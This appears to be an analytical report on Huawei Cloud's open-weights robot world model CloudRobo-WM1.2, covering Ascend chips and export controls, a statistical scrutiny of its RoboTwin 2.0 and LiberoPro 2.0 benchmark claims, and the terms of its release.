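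Better software alone can produce gains of this size. Training throughput for DreamZero rose to nearly four times its earlier level, according to the version 0.3 notes, after changes that included sharding and a more efficient way of sending work to Nvidia chips. Huawei Cloud could make its figure more useful by reporting tokens or robot attempts processed per second per chip, for a named model on both Ascend and Nvidia. *Periodic Asynchrony* uses a measure of this kind, training tokens per second per device.

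The speed-up also has no established connection to WM1.2. The launch reports describe pretraining on recordings, with no mention of Huawei Cloud using RLinf or reinforcement learning to train the model.

### Export controls and the supply of chips

A Chinese robotics company that relies on Nvidia can't be sure which chips it will be able to buy next year, because the United States has repeatedly changed its export rules. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to meet the earlier limits. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers. The controls were still causing disputes a year later. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers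 with Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

Ascend frees such a company from some of that uncertainty, but individual Ascend chips are slower than Nvidia's. The 910C peaks at roughly 750 trillion BF16 operations per second, which is about three quarters of the H100's peak and a third of the peak of the B200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. Peak figures are only a rough guide, because training speed also depends on memory, connections and software. There is no published comparison of WM1.2 on the two companies' chips.

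Huawei tries to make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. In September 2025 it announced the Atlas 950 and 960 SuperPoDs, which link up to 8,192 and 15,488 Ascend chips respectively, and said they would remain the most powerful systems of their kind for years, Huanqiu reported. Huawei planned to release the 950 at the end of 2026 and the 960 a year later. Larger systems use more electricity and more chips, and Huawei may not be able to supply enough chips. Supply was already a concern in June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. That estimate is old and comes from a government trying to limit Huawei's production.

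Pretraining a robot model of the size assumed above would use only a tiny fraction of that supply. The shortage would affect Huawei Cloud's customers more, since they would compete with developers of large language models for chips every time they post-trained WM1.2 or ran it in the cloud.

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department warned that using certain Ascend chips, including the 910C, could violate American export rules. Developers outside China, such as European companies, may therefore prefer to try WM1.2 on Nvidia hardware for legal as well as practical reasons.

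### For and against a separate software stack

TMTPost argues for a Chinese stack by citing two events in the week before the launch. On 9 November Nvidia released GR00T 2, its latest robot model, and two days later Huang resigned. TMTPost says that everyone who had built on Nvidia's technology then had to reconsider their plans, and that the more data and tools a developer adapts to one supplier, the harder it is to leave.

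The point about switching costs is sound, but the resignation is a poor example. Nvidia reinstated Huang on 23 November, as NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026), and a change of chief executive does not stop existing chips or software from working. Export controls are a much stronger argument because they can cut off the supply.

The same argument applies to Huawei. A company that moves its data, training code and robots to Ascend depends on Huawei's prices, production and software updates instead of Nvidia's. It also gives up some help from the larger group of developers who use CUDA. If a new robot policy appears first for Nvidia chips, someone has to adapt it for Ascend, and the π0.5 guide shows how much detailed work that can take.

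In practice the two stacks overlap. To follow the Wan2.2 guide, users of Huawei's training software download Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open-source library for training large models, and copy part of it into their installation. The examples also rely on PyTorch and LeRobot, both developed largely outside China. Huawei Cloud's CloudRobo platform supports graphics processors as well as Ascend chips, according to East Money.

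Another approach is to make the software work across many chips, which would let a robotics company change chip suppliers without rewriting all its software. FlagOS, developed with several chipmakers, provides a common set of operations and tools, and its developers have released a version of the robot model RoboBrain-X0 for Ascend. The work isn't finished, though. The FlagOS page directs users to a separate code repository to fine-tune the model on Ascend or use it on robots from makers other than AgileX.

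An official Nvidia version of WM1.2 would serve a similar purpose. Chinese companies could still train on Ascend, while researchers elsewhere could test the model on hardware they already have. But it would reduce the demand for Ascend that an open model can create, so Huawei Cloud has a commercial reason to leave that work to others.

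## What the two benchmark rankings show

CloudRobo-WM1.2 came first on two benchmarks, Phoenix reports, averaging 88.98 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0 and 81.7 per cent on "LiberoPro 2.0". These results are Huawei Cloud's main evidence that Ascend can produce a leading robot model, and according to TMTPost, the company takes them to mean that Chinese computing power can train a world-leading one. Phoenix calls the results officially published, which most likely means by Huawei Cloud rather than by the teams behind the benchmarks.

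CloudRobo-WM1.2's first place on RoboTwin 2.0 is doubtful, because several other models have higher published scores. Outsiders can't yet check its first place on LiberoPro 2.0, because there seems to be no public description of that version and no rival model's score on it.

### Fifty tasks for two arms

*RoboTwin 2.0* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presented a simulation benchmark for two-armed robots and a generator of training data. The benchmark has 50 tasks, such as picking up two bottles at once, putting bread in a basket and dropping bottles into a dustbin. According to *LeanWAM* (2026), developers normally use the Aloha-AgileX robot in the benchmark.

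An attempt at the dustbin task succeeds if the bottles end up in the dustbin before time runs out. *Evo-1 · RoboTwin Checkpoint*, the model card of a small vision-language-action model (VLA), describes a typical set-up. Each action consists of 14 numbers for the two arms, and the policy gets 100 attempts at each of 50 tasks, or 5,000 in total.

The benchmark has an easy setting with plain ("clean") scenes and a hard setting in which the simulator randomly varies features such as the lighting, the background and the clutter on the table. A policy that has learned to find a cup by its contrast with a white table may miss it on a patterned one.

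Before the test, developers train a model on demonstrations of the same 50 tasks. The standard protocol provides 50 clean demonstrations of each task, or 2,500 in total. Evo-1, trained this way, succeeded in 65.7 per cent of attempts in the easy setting. Developers can also use the benchmark's data generator to add demonstrations from randomised scenes. Training on both kinds exposes a model to altered scenes, so the hard setting differs much less from its training data.

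A RoboTwin score is close to meaningless without its protocol. Two pages on Wizwand, a site that collects published benchmark results, give very different averages for π0, the predecessor of π0.5. It averages 58.4 per cent on *Bimanual Robotic Manipulation on RoboTwin Hard 2.0* and 7 per cent on *Robotic Manipulation on Dual-Arm RoboTwin Hard mode 2.0*. The most likely reason is different training data, but neither page lists the training data, and the averages may also cover different tasks.

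### How precise is 88.98 per cent?

Even a fixed model would not get exactly the same score twice, because the scenes vary and the model starts each run from random noise. If the model succeeds in a share $p$ of $n$ independent attempts, the 95 per cent margin of error is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8898 \times 0.1102}{5000}} \approx \pm 0.0087$$

With the usual protocol of 5,000 attempts, the margin of error would be about 0.9 percentage points either way, so the model's true success rate would probably be between 88.1 and 89.8 per cent. A score of 88.98 per cent is exactly 4,449 successes in 5,000 attempts. But it is also 8,898 successes in 10,000, which would be the number of attempts if Huawei Cloud had averaged the easy and hard settings, and the margin would then be 0.6 points.

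The formula treats all attempts as equally difficult. Since each of the 50 tasks gets exactly 100 attempts, the real margin is a little smaller if some tasks are easy and others hard. For example, success rates of 99 per cent on 40 tasks and 48.9 per cent on the other 10 also average 88.98 per cent, but with a margin of 0.7 points. The margin is larger if many attempts start from nearly identical scenes, because those attempts tend to succeed or fail together.

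The margin also covers only one trained checkpoint. Training begins with random choices, so a second run on the same data produces a slightly different model. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports that three training runs of π0 averaged 88.5 per cent on LIBERO, a simpler benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. With 20 attempts at each of LIBERO's 40 tasks, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, which leaves a standard deviation of roughly one point from training. Three runs are too few for a good estimate, but they suggest that a one-point lead of one robot model over another means very little.

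### First among which models?

By January 2026, LingBot-VA, which uses a blurred prediction of the scene to guide its actions, had averaged 91.55 per cent in the hard setting, according to Wizwand. Motus followed with 87 per cent, π0.5 with 76.8 and X-VLA with 72.8. WM1.2's 88.98 per cent, ten months later, would put it second on that list. Fast-WAM and OpenWAM, both described earlier, also have higher published averages on RoboTwin 2.0 than WM1.2, at 91.8 and 92.4 per cent respectively.

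LingBot-VA leads WM1.2 by 2.6 points. If both teams made 5,000 attempts under the same conditions, the margin of error for the difference is 1.2 points, so sampling error alone would not explain the gap. If each model's score also varies between training runs with a standard deviation of one point, the margin grows to about 3 points and the two models could be equally good. The figures would not put WM1.2 ahead in either case.

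Huawei Cloud's claim could still be right if the company used a different protocol. The text of the launch reports in Phoenix, Zhidongxi and TMTPost doesn't specify the training set, the setting, a leaderboard or the date of the comparison. RoboTwin has a public leaderboard, which the project's *RoboTwin Bimanual Robotic Manipulation Platform* page links to, but the reports don't connect the result to it.

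| Huawei Cloud's training data | Setting behind the 88.98 | Comparison with LingBot-VA's 91.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and randomised | Hard | WM1.2 is 2.6 points behind |
| Clean and randomised | Average of easy and hard | WM1.2 is behind unless LingBot-VA scored below 86.4 in the easy setting |
| Clean and randomised | Easy | WM1.2 is behind unless LingBot-VA did worse in easy scenes than in hard ones |
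| Clean only | Any | The scores are not comparable, and WM1.2 may be first in its class |

The comparisons in the first three rows assume that LingBot-VA was also trained on clean and randomised scenes, but the evidence for this is indirect. The model card *LAWAM RoboTwin SFT Release* traces its training data to a public LingBot-VA dataset whose name includes "clean-and-aug", where "aug" presumably stands for augmented. The name doesn't prove that the model that scored 91.55 per cent was trained on the whole dataset.

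The choice of setting alone is unlikely to justify the claim to first place. For the average of easy and hard to favour WM1.2, LingBot-VA would have had to score at least five points lower in plain scenes than in randomised ones, which would be strange. The claim could hold if WM1.2 was trained on only 2,500 clean demonstrations. An average of 88.98 per cent after such limited training would put it far ahead of Evo-1 and might well deserve first place, especially if the average included the hard setting. Public information doesn't show whether WM1.2 was trained this way.

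Huawei Cloud may also have compared WM1.2 only with models entered on a particular leaderboard or listed in its own table. TMTPost notes that the world's leading models have taken turns at the top of both benchmarks, so even a correct claim to first place should include a date. On the published figures, WM1.2 is first on RoboTwin 2.0 only under some condition that the launch reports don't state.

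If the 88.98 per cent score is accurate, WM1.2 is within about three or four points of the best published results. That is close enough to show, as Huawei Cloud argues, that a model trained on Ascend can compete, even without ranking first, although part of its performance may come from a video generator trained on other chips.

### How a robot can pass a test from memory

LIBERO, the benchmark behind LiberoPro 2.0, uses a single simulated Franka arm. *LeanWAM* describes LIBERO's four suites of ten tasks each. One suite varies the layout of the same objects, another the object to be handled, and a third the goal within a fixed scene. The fourth, called LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10, has tasks that chain several steps, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door.

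Good models now succeed in well over 90 per cent of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argued that these scores mostly reflect memory. They describe a task as an instruction $l$, an environment $e$ and a goal $G$, where the environment consists of the visual surroundings $\mathcal{W}$, the objects $\mathcal{O}$ and their starting positions $R_0$:

$$\mathcal{T} = (l, e, G), \qquad e = (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{O}, R_0)$$

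LIBERO changes only $R_0$ between training and testing, and the change is so small that a person can hardly see it. If a cup is always within about a centimetre of the same place, a policy can succeed by repeating one memorised movement.

Zhou and colleagues, mainly at Huazhong University of Science and Technology, tested this by changing the scenes and instructions. They told a model to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, but replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup. The arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", it still fetched the dressing. They also gradually moved the object away from its usual position. The success of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the shift exceeded 0.2 of the simulator's units, while π0.5 lasted until about 0.4.

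The benchmark is partly why nonsense instructions make little difference. If a scene always comes with the same instruction in training, the network can identify the task from the picture alone and doesn't need to learn to use the words.

LIBERO-PRO turns these experiments into a benchmark with five kinds of change. It alters the colour, texture or size of objects, moves objects to new positions, rewords the instruction, gives the robot a different goal, or changes the surroundings. Each model gets 50 attempts per task. The success rates below, in per cent, are averages across the four suites on the project's *LIBERO PRO Webpage*.

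| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 92.3 | 96.5 |
| Appearance of objects | 93.0 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 97.3 | 90.5 | 95.8 |
| Surroundings | 68.0 | 38.8 | 52.8 |
| Positions of objects | 0.0 | 0.0 | 20.8 |
| Task | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

In Zhou and colleagues' results, performance collapsed to zero when objects moved or the task changed, but new colours and new wording made almost no difference. They attribute this apparent robustness mostly to memorisation too, since rewording an instruction doesn't affect a policy that ignores the words. Their abstract, however, gives the impression that performance collapses in general, and their introduction mentions severe sensitivity to rewording.

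The results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With objects in new positions, π0.5 averaged 38 per cent on the suite with varying goals. It succeeded in 88 to 98 per cent of attempts at four of the ten tasks and in none at the other six. A somewhat different choice of positions could have produced a much higher or lower average, so revising a benchmark's scenes even slightly can change the scores a lot.

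### One benchmark, several averages

Researchers who report a LIBERO-PRO average don't all count the same things. The average for π0 ranges from 54.7 to 0.3 per cent.

*An Action Is Worth One Patch* includes the unaltered LIBERO tasks in its average, which raises the score. Wizwand's *Robotic Manipulation on LIBERO-Pro (test)* leaves them out and counts four of the five kinds of change, omitting changes to the surroundings. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* counts all five, and *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) reports only the two on which models do worst.

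| Source | What the average includes | π0 | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Action Is Worth One Patch* | Unaltered tasks, objects, positions, wording, task | 54.7 | PatchWAM 57.9 |
| Wizwand | Objects, positions, wording, task | 45.3 | PRTS 58.8, π0.5 53.3 |
| *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* | Objects, positions, wording, task, surroundings | 36.0 | π0 with the paper's method 40.5 |
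| *Video Prediction Policy 2* | Positions, task | 0.3 | VPP2 45.0, π0.5 11.0 |

PatchWAM's average (57.9) is higher than VPP2's (45.0), but the two are calculated differently. PatchWAM succeeded in only 8.8 per cent of attempts with objects in new positions and 5.0 per cent with changed tasks, so its average would be about 7 if calculated the same way as VPP2's.

The number of attempts differs too. Kapoor and colleagues ran 2,000 attempts for each kind of change, after training only on the original LIBERO demonstrations. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) used the official four suites and four kinds of change, with 20 attempts per task, or 3,200 in total. VPP2 made 800 attempts. At a success rate of 81.7 per cent, the margin of error would be 1.3 points with 3,200 attempts and 2.7 points with 800.

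### What is LiberoPro 2.0?

Neither Zhou and colleagues' paper nor their project page mentions a version 2.0. The news list in *hf libero pro*, a packaged copy of the benchmark, ends in November 2025 with an upload of task files and doesn't mention one either. The name seems to occur only in connection with WM1.2. It is therefore unknown what version 2.0 changes, who maintains it and which other models have been tested on it.

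Somebody may have copied the "2.0" from RoboTwin 2.0 by mistake. A journalist at the launch is unlikely to have made the mistake, because Le Fil Robotique's summary of Huawei Cloud's documentation two weeks later uses the same name. Alternatively, Huawei Cloud may have used a new version of the benchmark that the benchmark's developers have barely publicised, or modified the benchmark.

Scores from the first version can't fill the gap. Suppose version 2.0 counted the same four kinds of change as Wizwand's table, and WM1.2 reached 97 per cent with altered objects and with new wording. To average 81.7, it would then need about 66 per cent on the two difficult kinds, new positions and new tasks:

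$$\frac{97 + 97 + 66.4 + 66.4}{4} = 81.7$$

That would be impressive, but the same average could be fairly ordinary if version 2.0 also counts the unaltered tasks, moves the objects less far, or gives developers altered scenes to train on. Training on altered scenes can by itself raise scores greatly, as it did for ZimaBlue on LIBERO-Plus.

Readers can't judge the claim until Huawei Cloud publishes the test scenes, the training data, the score for each kind of change and the list of rivals. First place among two entrants, for example, would mean much less than first place among twenty. TMTPost describes LiberoPro 2.0 as a widely recognised testing ground. That description fits the original LIBERO-PRO reasonably well, but there is no sign that it applies to the new version.

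### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate doesn't measure how the robot reached the goal. Zhou and colleagues count an attempt as successful if the goal is met at any moment before the time limit. A robot that sets the cup down on the tray therefore succeeds even if its next movement would have knocked the cup off again. A clumsy movement that bumps into things on the way also counts the same as a smooth one if both end in the right place.

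An overall average also mixes very different tasks. In the hard setting of RoboTwin 2.0, Wizwand divides the tasks by "horizon", apparently the number of stages in a task. X-VLA scored 72.8 overall, but it succeeded in 82.5 per cent of attempts at tasks with a horizon of one and 55.9 per cent at those with a horizon of two. The overall score would be a poor guide for a factory that needs the robot for two-stage jobs. Huawei Cloud's average may hide similar differences, but the launch reports include no scores for individual tasks.

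The two benchmarks also do not cover all the ways a workplace can differ from the training data. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 altered tasks, some with a moved camera. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that scores above 95 per cent on ordinary benchmarks may hide fundamental weaknesses. Fast-WAM's success rate on LIBERO-Plus, for example, was only about half its rate on LIBERO. Huawei Cloud says WM1.2's depth and point clouds address moved cameras, among other problems, so a LIBERO-Plus score would test the company's explanation of why the model works.

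Meituan's *LIBERO-X* benchmark changes the layout, objects and wording at the same time, across five levels of difficulty. Conditions in a real shop rarely change one at a time. If a policy keeps 90 per cent of its successes under each of three changes, and their effects are independent, it keeps only 73 per cent under all three together. The original LIBERO tends to pair a scene with one task and very similar movements, which makes memorising easy, so LIBERO-X has its own training set of 2,520 human-controlled demonstrations covering 600 tasks in 100 scenes.

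RoboDojo is harder than RoboTwin 2.0 or LIBERO. In July 2026 its leading model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, averaged only 20.07, although other models may have overtaken it since. The launch reports include no WM1.2 results for RoboDojo, LIBERO-Plus or LIBERO-X. The best models score around 90 per cent on RoboTwin 2.0, which leaves little room for them to differ, so a harder benchmark would separate WM1.2 from its rivals more clearly.

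All of these tests, including the difficult ones, take place in a simulator. Zhidongxi writes in its report on the launch that competition will depend on success in real settings, transfer between robot bodies and the cost of deployment, not only on rankings.

### Repeating the tests

Le Fil Robotique reports that the 30 November release supports evaluation on both benchmarks, so outsiders can now run the tests themselves. None of the coverage mentions anyone outside the company repeating the results, but the release is less than a week old.

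Anyone trying to reproduce the scores would need the right weights. Huawei Cloud describes the release as a pretrained base model, whereas RoboTwin and LIBERO scores normally come from models trained further on the benchmark's own demonstrations. The three checkpoints could be a base model plus one version for each benchmark, but this is a guess. If all three are base models, outsiders would have to do that further training themselves, and a lower score could then be due to their training rather than a fault in Huawei Cloud's result.

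They would also need to know which of the four inference modes produced the scores. If the 88.98 per cent came from the backbone, it would be weak evidence of how well the fast mode that TMTPost recommends for deployed robots performs.

The Ascend software should not be a serious obstacle. starVLA's *RoboTwin Evaluation*, a guide to running the benchmark with an open-source robot-learning toolkit, describes a set-up in which the policy and the simulator run in separate software environments and exchange data. The same arrangement should allow WM1.2 to run on a rented Ascend server while the simulator runs on an Nvidia graphics card. starVLA's developers have checked their set-up on Nvidia's RTX 4090, a card made for gaming PCs.

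The model card *ImageWAM FLUX.2 4B RoboTwin* warns that results may change with a different simulator version, camera positions or normalisation statistics. A failed attempt to reproduce Huawei Cloud's figure would therefore not be enough to show that the figure was wrong.

With the correct checkpoint and settings, a rough check takes only 500 attempts, ten at each RoboTwin task. The margin of error is then 2.7 points, which is enough to tell 89 per cent from 80, but not from 91.55. With the full 5,000 attempts, a second run should be within about 1.2 points of Huawei Cloud's score in 19 out of 20 cases. A result of 88 per cent would confirm the original figure, while 85 would point to a real difference between the two tests.

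Reproducing the score would not establish whether WM1.2 or LingBot-VA performs better. That would require training both models on the same demonstrations and running them in the same scenes, preferably with several training runs of each.

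## What was opened, and on what terms

Outsiders can run CloudRobo-WM1.2 and train it further, but they cannot reproduce it from what Huawei Cloud has published. The files on GitCode reportedly include the weights and the code for running and post-training the model. They do not include the pretraining data, the full training framework or a library of Ascend code for world action models (WAMs). Huawei Cloud released the files under a licence it wrote itself.

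### What the release contains

Le Fil Robotique briefly summarises the release, based on Pandaily's report. The promises come from launch coverage in Zhidongxi and TMTPost.

| Item | Promise on 16 November | Status after 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Public | Three BF16 checkpoints |
| Inference code | Public | Released |
| Post-training code | Public | Released |
| Written best practices | Public | Not in the summary |
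| Container image for Ascend | None reported | Released |
| Support for testing on the two benchmarks | None reported | Released |
| Code of the training framework | Core partners only | Not in the summary |
| Ascend code library for WAMs | Core partners only | Not in the summary |
| Pretraining data | None reported | Not in the summary |

Huawei Cloud kept its main promise and went slightly beyond it with the container image and benchmark support. The documentation may also include the best practices, which such a short summary could easily omit.

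The scope of those best practices is also unclear. Zhidongxi calls them best practices for pretraining, which could include the mixture of data, the order of the training stages and the settings for each. TMTPost calls them best practices for infrastructure, which might only explain how to set up servers and storage. Pretraining guidance would be much more useful to a developer who wants to train a similar model.

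Huawei Cloud also describes its CloudRobo platform as open. According to TMTPost, other companies can connect their models, data tools and training frameworks to it through programming interfaces, a command-line tool and a plug-in system. This kind of openness lets a developer use a rival's model on the platform, but does not provide the platform's source code or the right to run a copy elsewhere.

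### What a developer can do with the files

To run the model, a developer can rent an Ascend server, start the container image, load a checkpoint and supply camera images and an instruction. The robot may also need a matching file of normalisation statistics. Some copies of a release may lack this file, as Dexbotic notes for DW05-Robotwin, so anyone downloading WM1.2 should check for it before connecting a real arm.

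Adapting the model to a new robot requires demonstrations from that robot. If a company records 50 demonstrations at two minutes each, including reset time, they would cost roughly 800 to 3,300 yuan at TMTPost's rates for robot data, compared with millions for a full pretraining set. This saving is the main practical benefit of free weights, although 50 demonstrations may not be enough for a difficult task.

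The checkpoints probably don't allow a developer to resume Huawei Cloud's pretraining exactly where it stopped. Training commonly uses 16 bytes per weight, but a BF16 checkpoint normally stores only two of them, leaving out the gradients and the optimizer's running averages. A developer can still post-train the model, because the software can start new running averages from zero.

The code should settle several questions the launch left open. Inference code has to define the network's layers, so it gives the number of parameters, the length of an action chunk and any attention mask between predicted scenes and actions. Running the four modes would show whether Action-only still predicts future scenes and then discards them. The post-training code must contain a loss function, though Huawei Cloud may have used a different one for pretraining.

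The weights could even show whether WM1.2 started from a public video generator. Further training usually leaves a network's weights fairly close to where they began, whereas two networks trained separately from random numbers have unrelated weights. To compare a layer of WM1.2 with the corresponding layer of a generator such as Wan2.2, a researcher can write each layer's $n$ weights as a list, $w$ and $w'$, and calculate their cosine similarity:

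$$\cos\theta = \frac{w \cdot w'}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert w'\rVert}$$

Two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers centred on zero have a similarity close to zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. A 3,072 × 3,072 weight matrix has about 9.4 million entries, so chance alone would give values of around 0.0003. A similarity of 0.5 across many layers would leave little doubt that one model descended from the other. A value near zero would be harder to interpret, because Huawei Cloud might have rearranged the layers or started from a different generator. The test needs no Ascend chips, and its result would affect how much of WM1.2's training can count as Ascend-native.

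Developers can in principle check the two benchmark scores if the release includes the checkpoints that produced them, or if developers can recreate those checkpoints.

The published files are not enough to retrain WM1.2 from scratch. A well-funded laboratory could write its own training framework, collect public robot recordings and use the architecture from the released code, but it would only get a similar model. If that model scored ten points lower, the laboratory could not tell whether the data, the training recipe or a mistake in its own software was the cause.

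### The licence

The release is covered by the "CloudRobo-WM License Agreement", according to Le Fil Robotique. Neither the outlet's summary nor the launch coverage gives the agreement's terms, so its rules on commercial use, redistribution, derivative models, fields of use and termination are unknown.

A manufacturer that post-trained WM1.2 to load trays and sold 500 arms with the adapted model inside would need permission to use the model commercially, modify it and pass the modified version on to customers. A restriction on fields of use could apply if a customer installed an arm in a hospital or a military depot. The manufacturer would also need to know whether the arms already sold could keep working if Huawei Cloud ended the licence.

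A standard licence would have settled most of these questions. Le Fil Robotique reports that another Chinese group, China Merchants, released the weights of its robot-reasoning model Lion-ER-35B-A3B in November 2026 under Apache 2.0, a widely used licence that permits commercial use, modification and redistribution as long as users keep certain notices. Companies' own licences vary much more. Meta's licences for its Llama language models, for example, allow most commercial use but require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. Huawei Cloud's agreement could be as permissive as Apache 2.0 or far stricter than Meta's.

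### Open weights, open-source software and open-source AI

Much of the coverage calls WM1.2 "open source", a term that covers several different degrees of openness.

A model has *open weights* if people outside the company can download its trained weights. The term has no official definition, and it doesn't mean that the training code or data is available, or that people are free to sell products based on the model. WM1.2 has open weights if the files on GitCode match Le Fil Robotique's description.

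*Open-source software* has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the most widely accepted definition, requires a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the source code in any field of work. A ban on commercial use would therefore disqualify the code, even if everyone could read it. Whether WM1.2's inference and post-training code qualifies depends on the terms of the agreement.

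For *open-source AI*, the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition in October 2024, because source code alone is not enough to understand or change a trained model. Users must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose, without asking permission. To make those freedoms usable in practice, the developer has to provide:

- the weights;
- the complete code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed the data;
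- enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The definition does not require the developer to publish all the data, and some advocates of free software consider this too lenient. A company that cannot share videos of people in their homes may keep them private, but it must describe where the videos came from and how it selected and processed them. It must also list any public or purchasable datasets it used.

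WM1.2 does not meet this definition, whatever its licence allows, because Huawei Cloud reserves the training framework's code for core partners. Its data disclosure also appears insufficient, because it gives the total number of hours but no breakdown or list of datasets has been reported. Some research groups disclose more. For example, the model card for OpenWAM's *pretrain_robot_only* lists the datasets behind the study's models, which gives other groups a starting point but meets only part of the definition.

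The most accurate description of the release is therefore "open weights, with code for inference and post-training". Huawei Cloud could make the code open-source by releasing it under an open-source licence. To make the whole system open-source AI, it would also have to publish the training framework and describe the data.

### Are Chinese world models generally closed?

TMTPost writes that most developers of Chinese world models don't release even the weights. It says the few exceptions mostly release only weights and inference code, without training data or matching tools, so users who download a model often cannot get it to run or train it further. If so, Huawei Cloud's release would be unusual.

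Several comparable Chinese models are already at least partly public. Unitree calls UnifoLM-WMA-0 open source, and Qiao reported in *China's Unitree Open-Sources World Model to Advance Robotics Ecosystem* that the company released the source code in September 2025, more than a year before WM1.2 launched. Li and colleagues released the code and weights of LingBot-VA with their paper. In the table, a dash marks an unconfirmed point.

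| Model | Weights | Code | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudRobo-WM1.2 (Huawei Cloud) | Public | Inference and post-training | No dataset named in the coverage |
| UnifoLM-WMA-0 (Unitree) | – | Public | – |
| DW05 (Dexmal) | Public | Inference, and reportedly training | – |
| LingBot-VA (Robbyant) | Public | Public | Public demonstrations for RoboTwin |
| GigaWorld-Policy-0.5 (GigaAI) | Public | – | – |

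Such lists need checking. The introduction to Dexmal's code repository for DW05 lists training code as released, but the entry for the initial release in July 2026 mentions only weights and inference code. Dexmal may have added the training code later, or the introduction may describe a plan. A developer would have to look for the training scripts to find out.

TMTPost argues that downloadable weights can also be awkward to use. The Hugging Face page for GigaWorld-Policy-0.5 opens with a sample program that prompts the model for a detailed picture of an astronaut in a jungle. It looks like a generic template for image generators and includes no robot camera images, joint readings or actions, so a robotics company needs different code to make a robot arm move. By this standard, Huawei Cloud's package is unusually convenient, since it reportedly includes inference code, post-training code and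 an environment with the necessary software already installed.

These examples don't disprove TMTPost's statement about *most* Chinese world models. The article cites a count of 59, so at least 30 would need public weights to prove it wrong, and the table confirms four, including WM1.2. Developers who publish their models are also easier to find than those who don't, so a list of well-known examples tends to make the field look more open than it is. TMTPost also says that third-party reports identify the lack of an open ecosystem as China's biggest weakness in this area, but it does not name those reports.

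Other Chinese developers had already published weights and code for models that predict both video and actions, which weakens the claim that Huawei Cloud's openness has no precedent. TMTPost makes its strongest claim about the training framework and the Ascend library, which it says no competitor has shared in this way. That is almost impossible to check, because companies often share source code privately with close partners and neither side has much reason to announce it.

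Models with freely downloadable weights can differ in whether their licences allow a company to sell a robot that uses them, so a developer choosing between the models in the table has to compare their licences as well as their files.

### Why Huawei Cloud opens some parts and not others

TMTPost attributes the difference between open and closed developers to what they sell. Nvidia can give models away because they increase demand for its chips and simulation software. For many Chinese start-ups, the model is the product and the basis for raising money, so publishing it would help competitors copy what makes the company valuable. Recipes for training and data mixing are especially sensitive while the technology is improving quickly.

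The explanation fits Unitree, which sells robots and, according to Qiao, released its code to build a wider community of developers. It fits GigaAI less well, since GigaAI specialises in world models and still published its weights. A start-up may gain more from attention, recruits and outside improvements than it loses by showing competitors a model it expects to replace within months.

Huawei Cloud's position is closer to Nvidia's, because a free model can bring customers to its computing power and development tools. A developer who downloads WM1.2 and follows the supplied instructions will rent Ascend chips for post-training, and may then use the CloudRobo platform to test and deploy the result. The larger contracts are for custom work. Phoenix notes that in September the street-cleaning equipment maker Fulongma announced a 200-million-yuan development contract with Huawei Cloud.

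Huawei Cloud also offers each project it approves up to 1 million yuan of Ascend cloud computing, according to East Money. The small single-camera pretraining run estimated earlier would take about 1,000 chip-days, or 24,000 chip-hours, so the maximum grant would cover it if a chip-hour cost less than about 42 yuan. For a developer with such a grant, the missing data and training software could be a bigger obstacle than the cost of chips.

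More than 16,500 developers use CloudRobo, according to Wu Xiaodong, East Money reports. At the launch, Huawei Cloud also said that 80 per cent of Chinese embodied-AI companies had chosen its Ascend cloud and that it was first in this market, The Paper reports. Zhidongxi cautions that "first" probably refers to the company's own count of customers, not revenue measured by a third party. A company could also have "chosen" Ascend for one small project while doing most of its training on Nvidia chips.

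This business model explains the free weights better than it explains the restricted code. If Huawei Cloud wants more people to train on Ascend, the Ascend library for WAMs is one of the most useful things it could publish. TMTPost describes a vicious circle in which limited openness leads to little feedback from developers, which slows improvement.

Reasonable arguments support the restriction. Code written for one cluster often depends on that cluster's network and storage, and supporting thousands of outside users would take engineers away from other work. Few companies have the data and chips to pretrain a world model, so a programme for selected partners might reach a large share of those that could use the code. Smaller developers mostly need post-training, which the public release covers.

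The restriction also gives robot makers that want the training code a reason to become core partners and commit more of their work to Ascend. Yicai's *Huawei Brings 'Seres Model' to Embodied AI With Yijiahe Partnership* describes a close partnership in which the robot maker Yijiahe contributes its knowledge of industries such as electricity supply, and Huawei Cloud contributes the platform, models and computing power. The two aim to find a workable business model in one industry before expanding to others. Yicai does not say whether Yijiahe has access to the restricted code.

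TMTPost expects the release to turn the means of producing world models into a public good, so that companies compete on their robots, data and industry knowledge. This is partly true for post-training, because a small company can now start from a model it could not have afforded to build, but the means of pretraining remain with Huawei Cloud and the partners it selects. Phoenix reports that Huawei Cloud has promised to keep opening models, tools and technical practices, but this general promise does not commit it to publishing the training framework or the data behind the next version.

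## From the model to working robots

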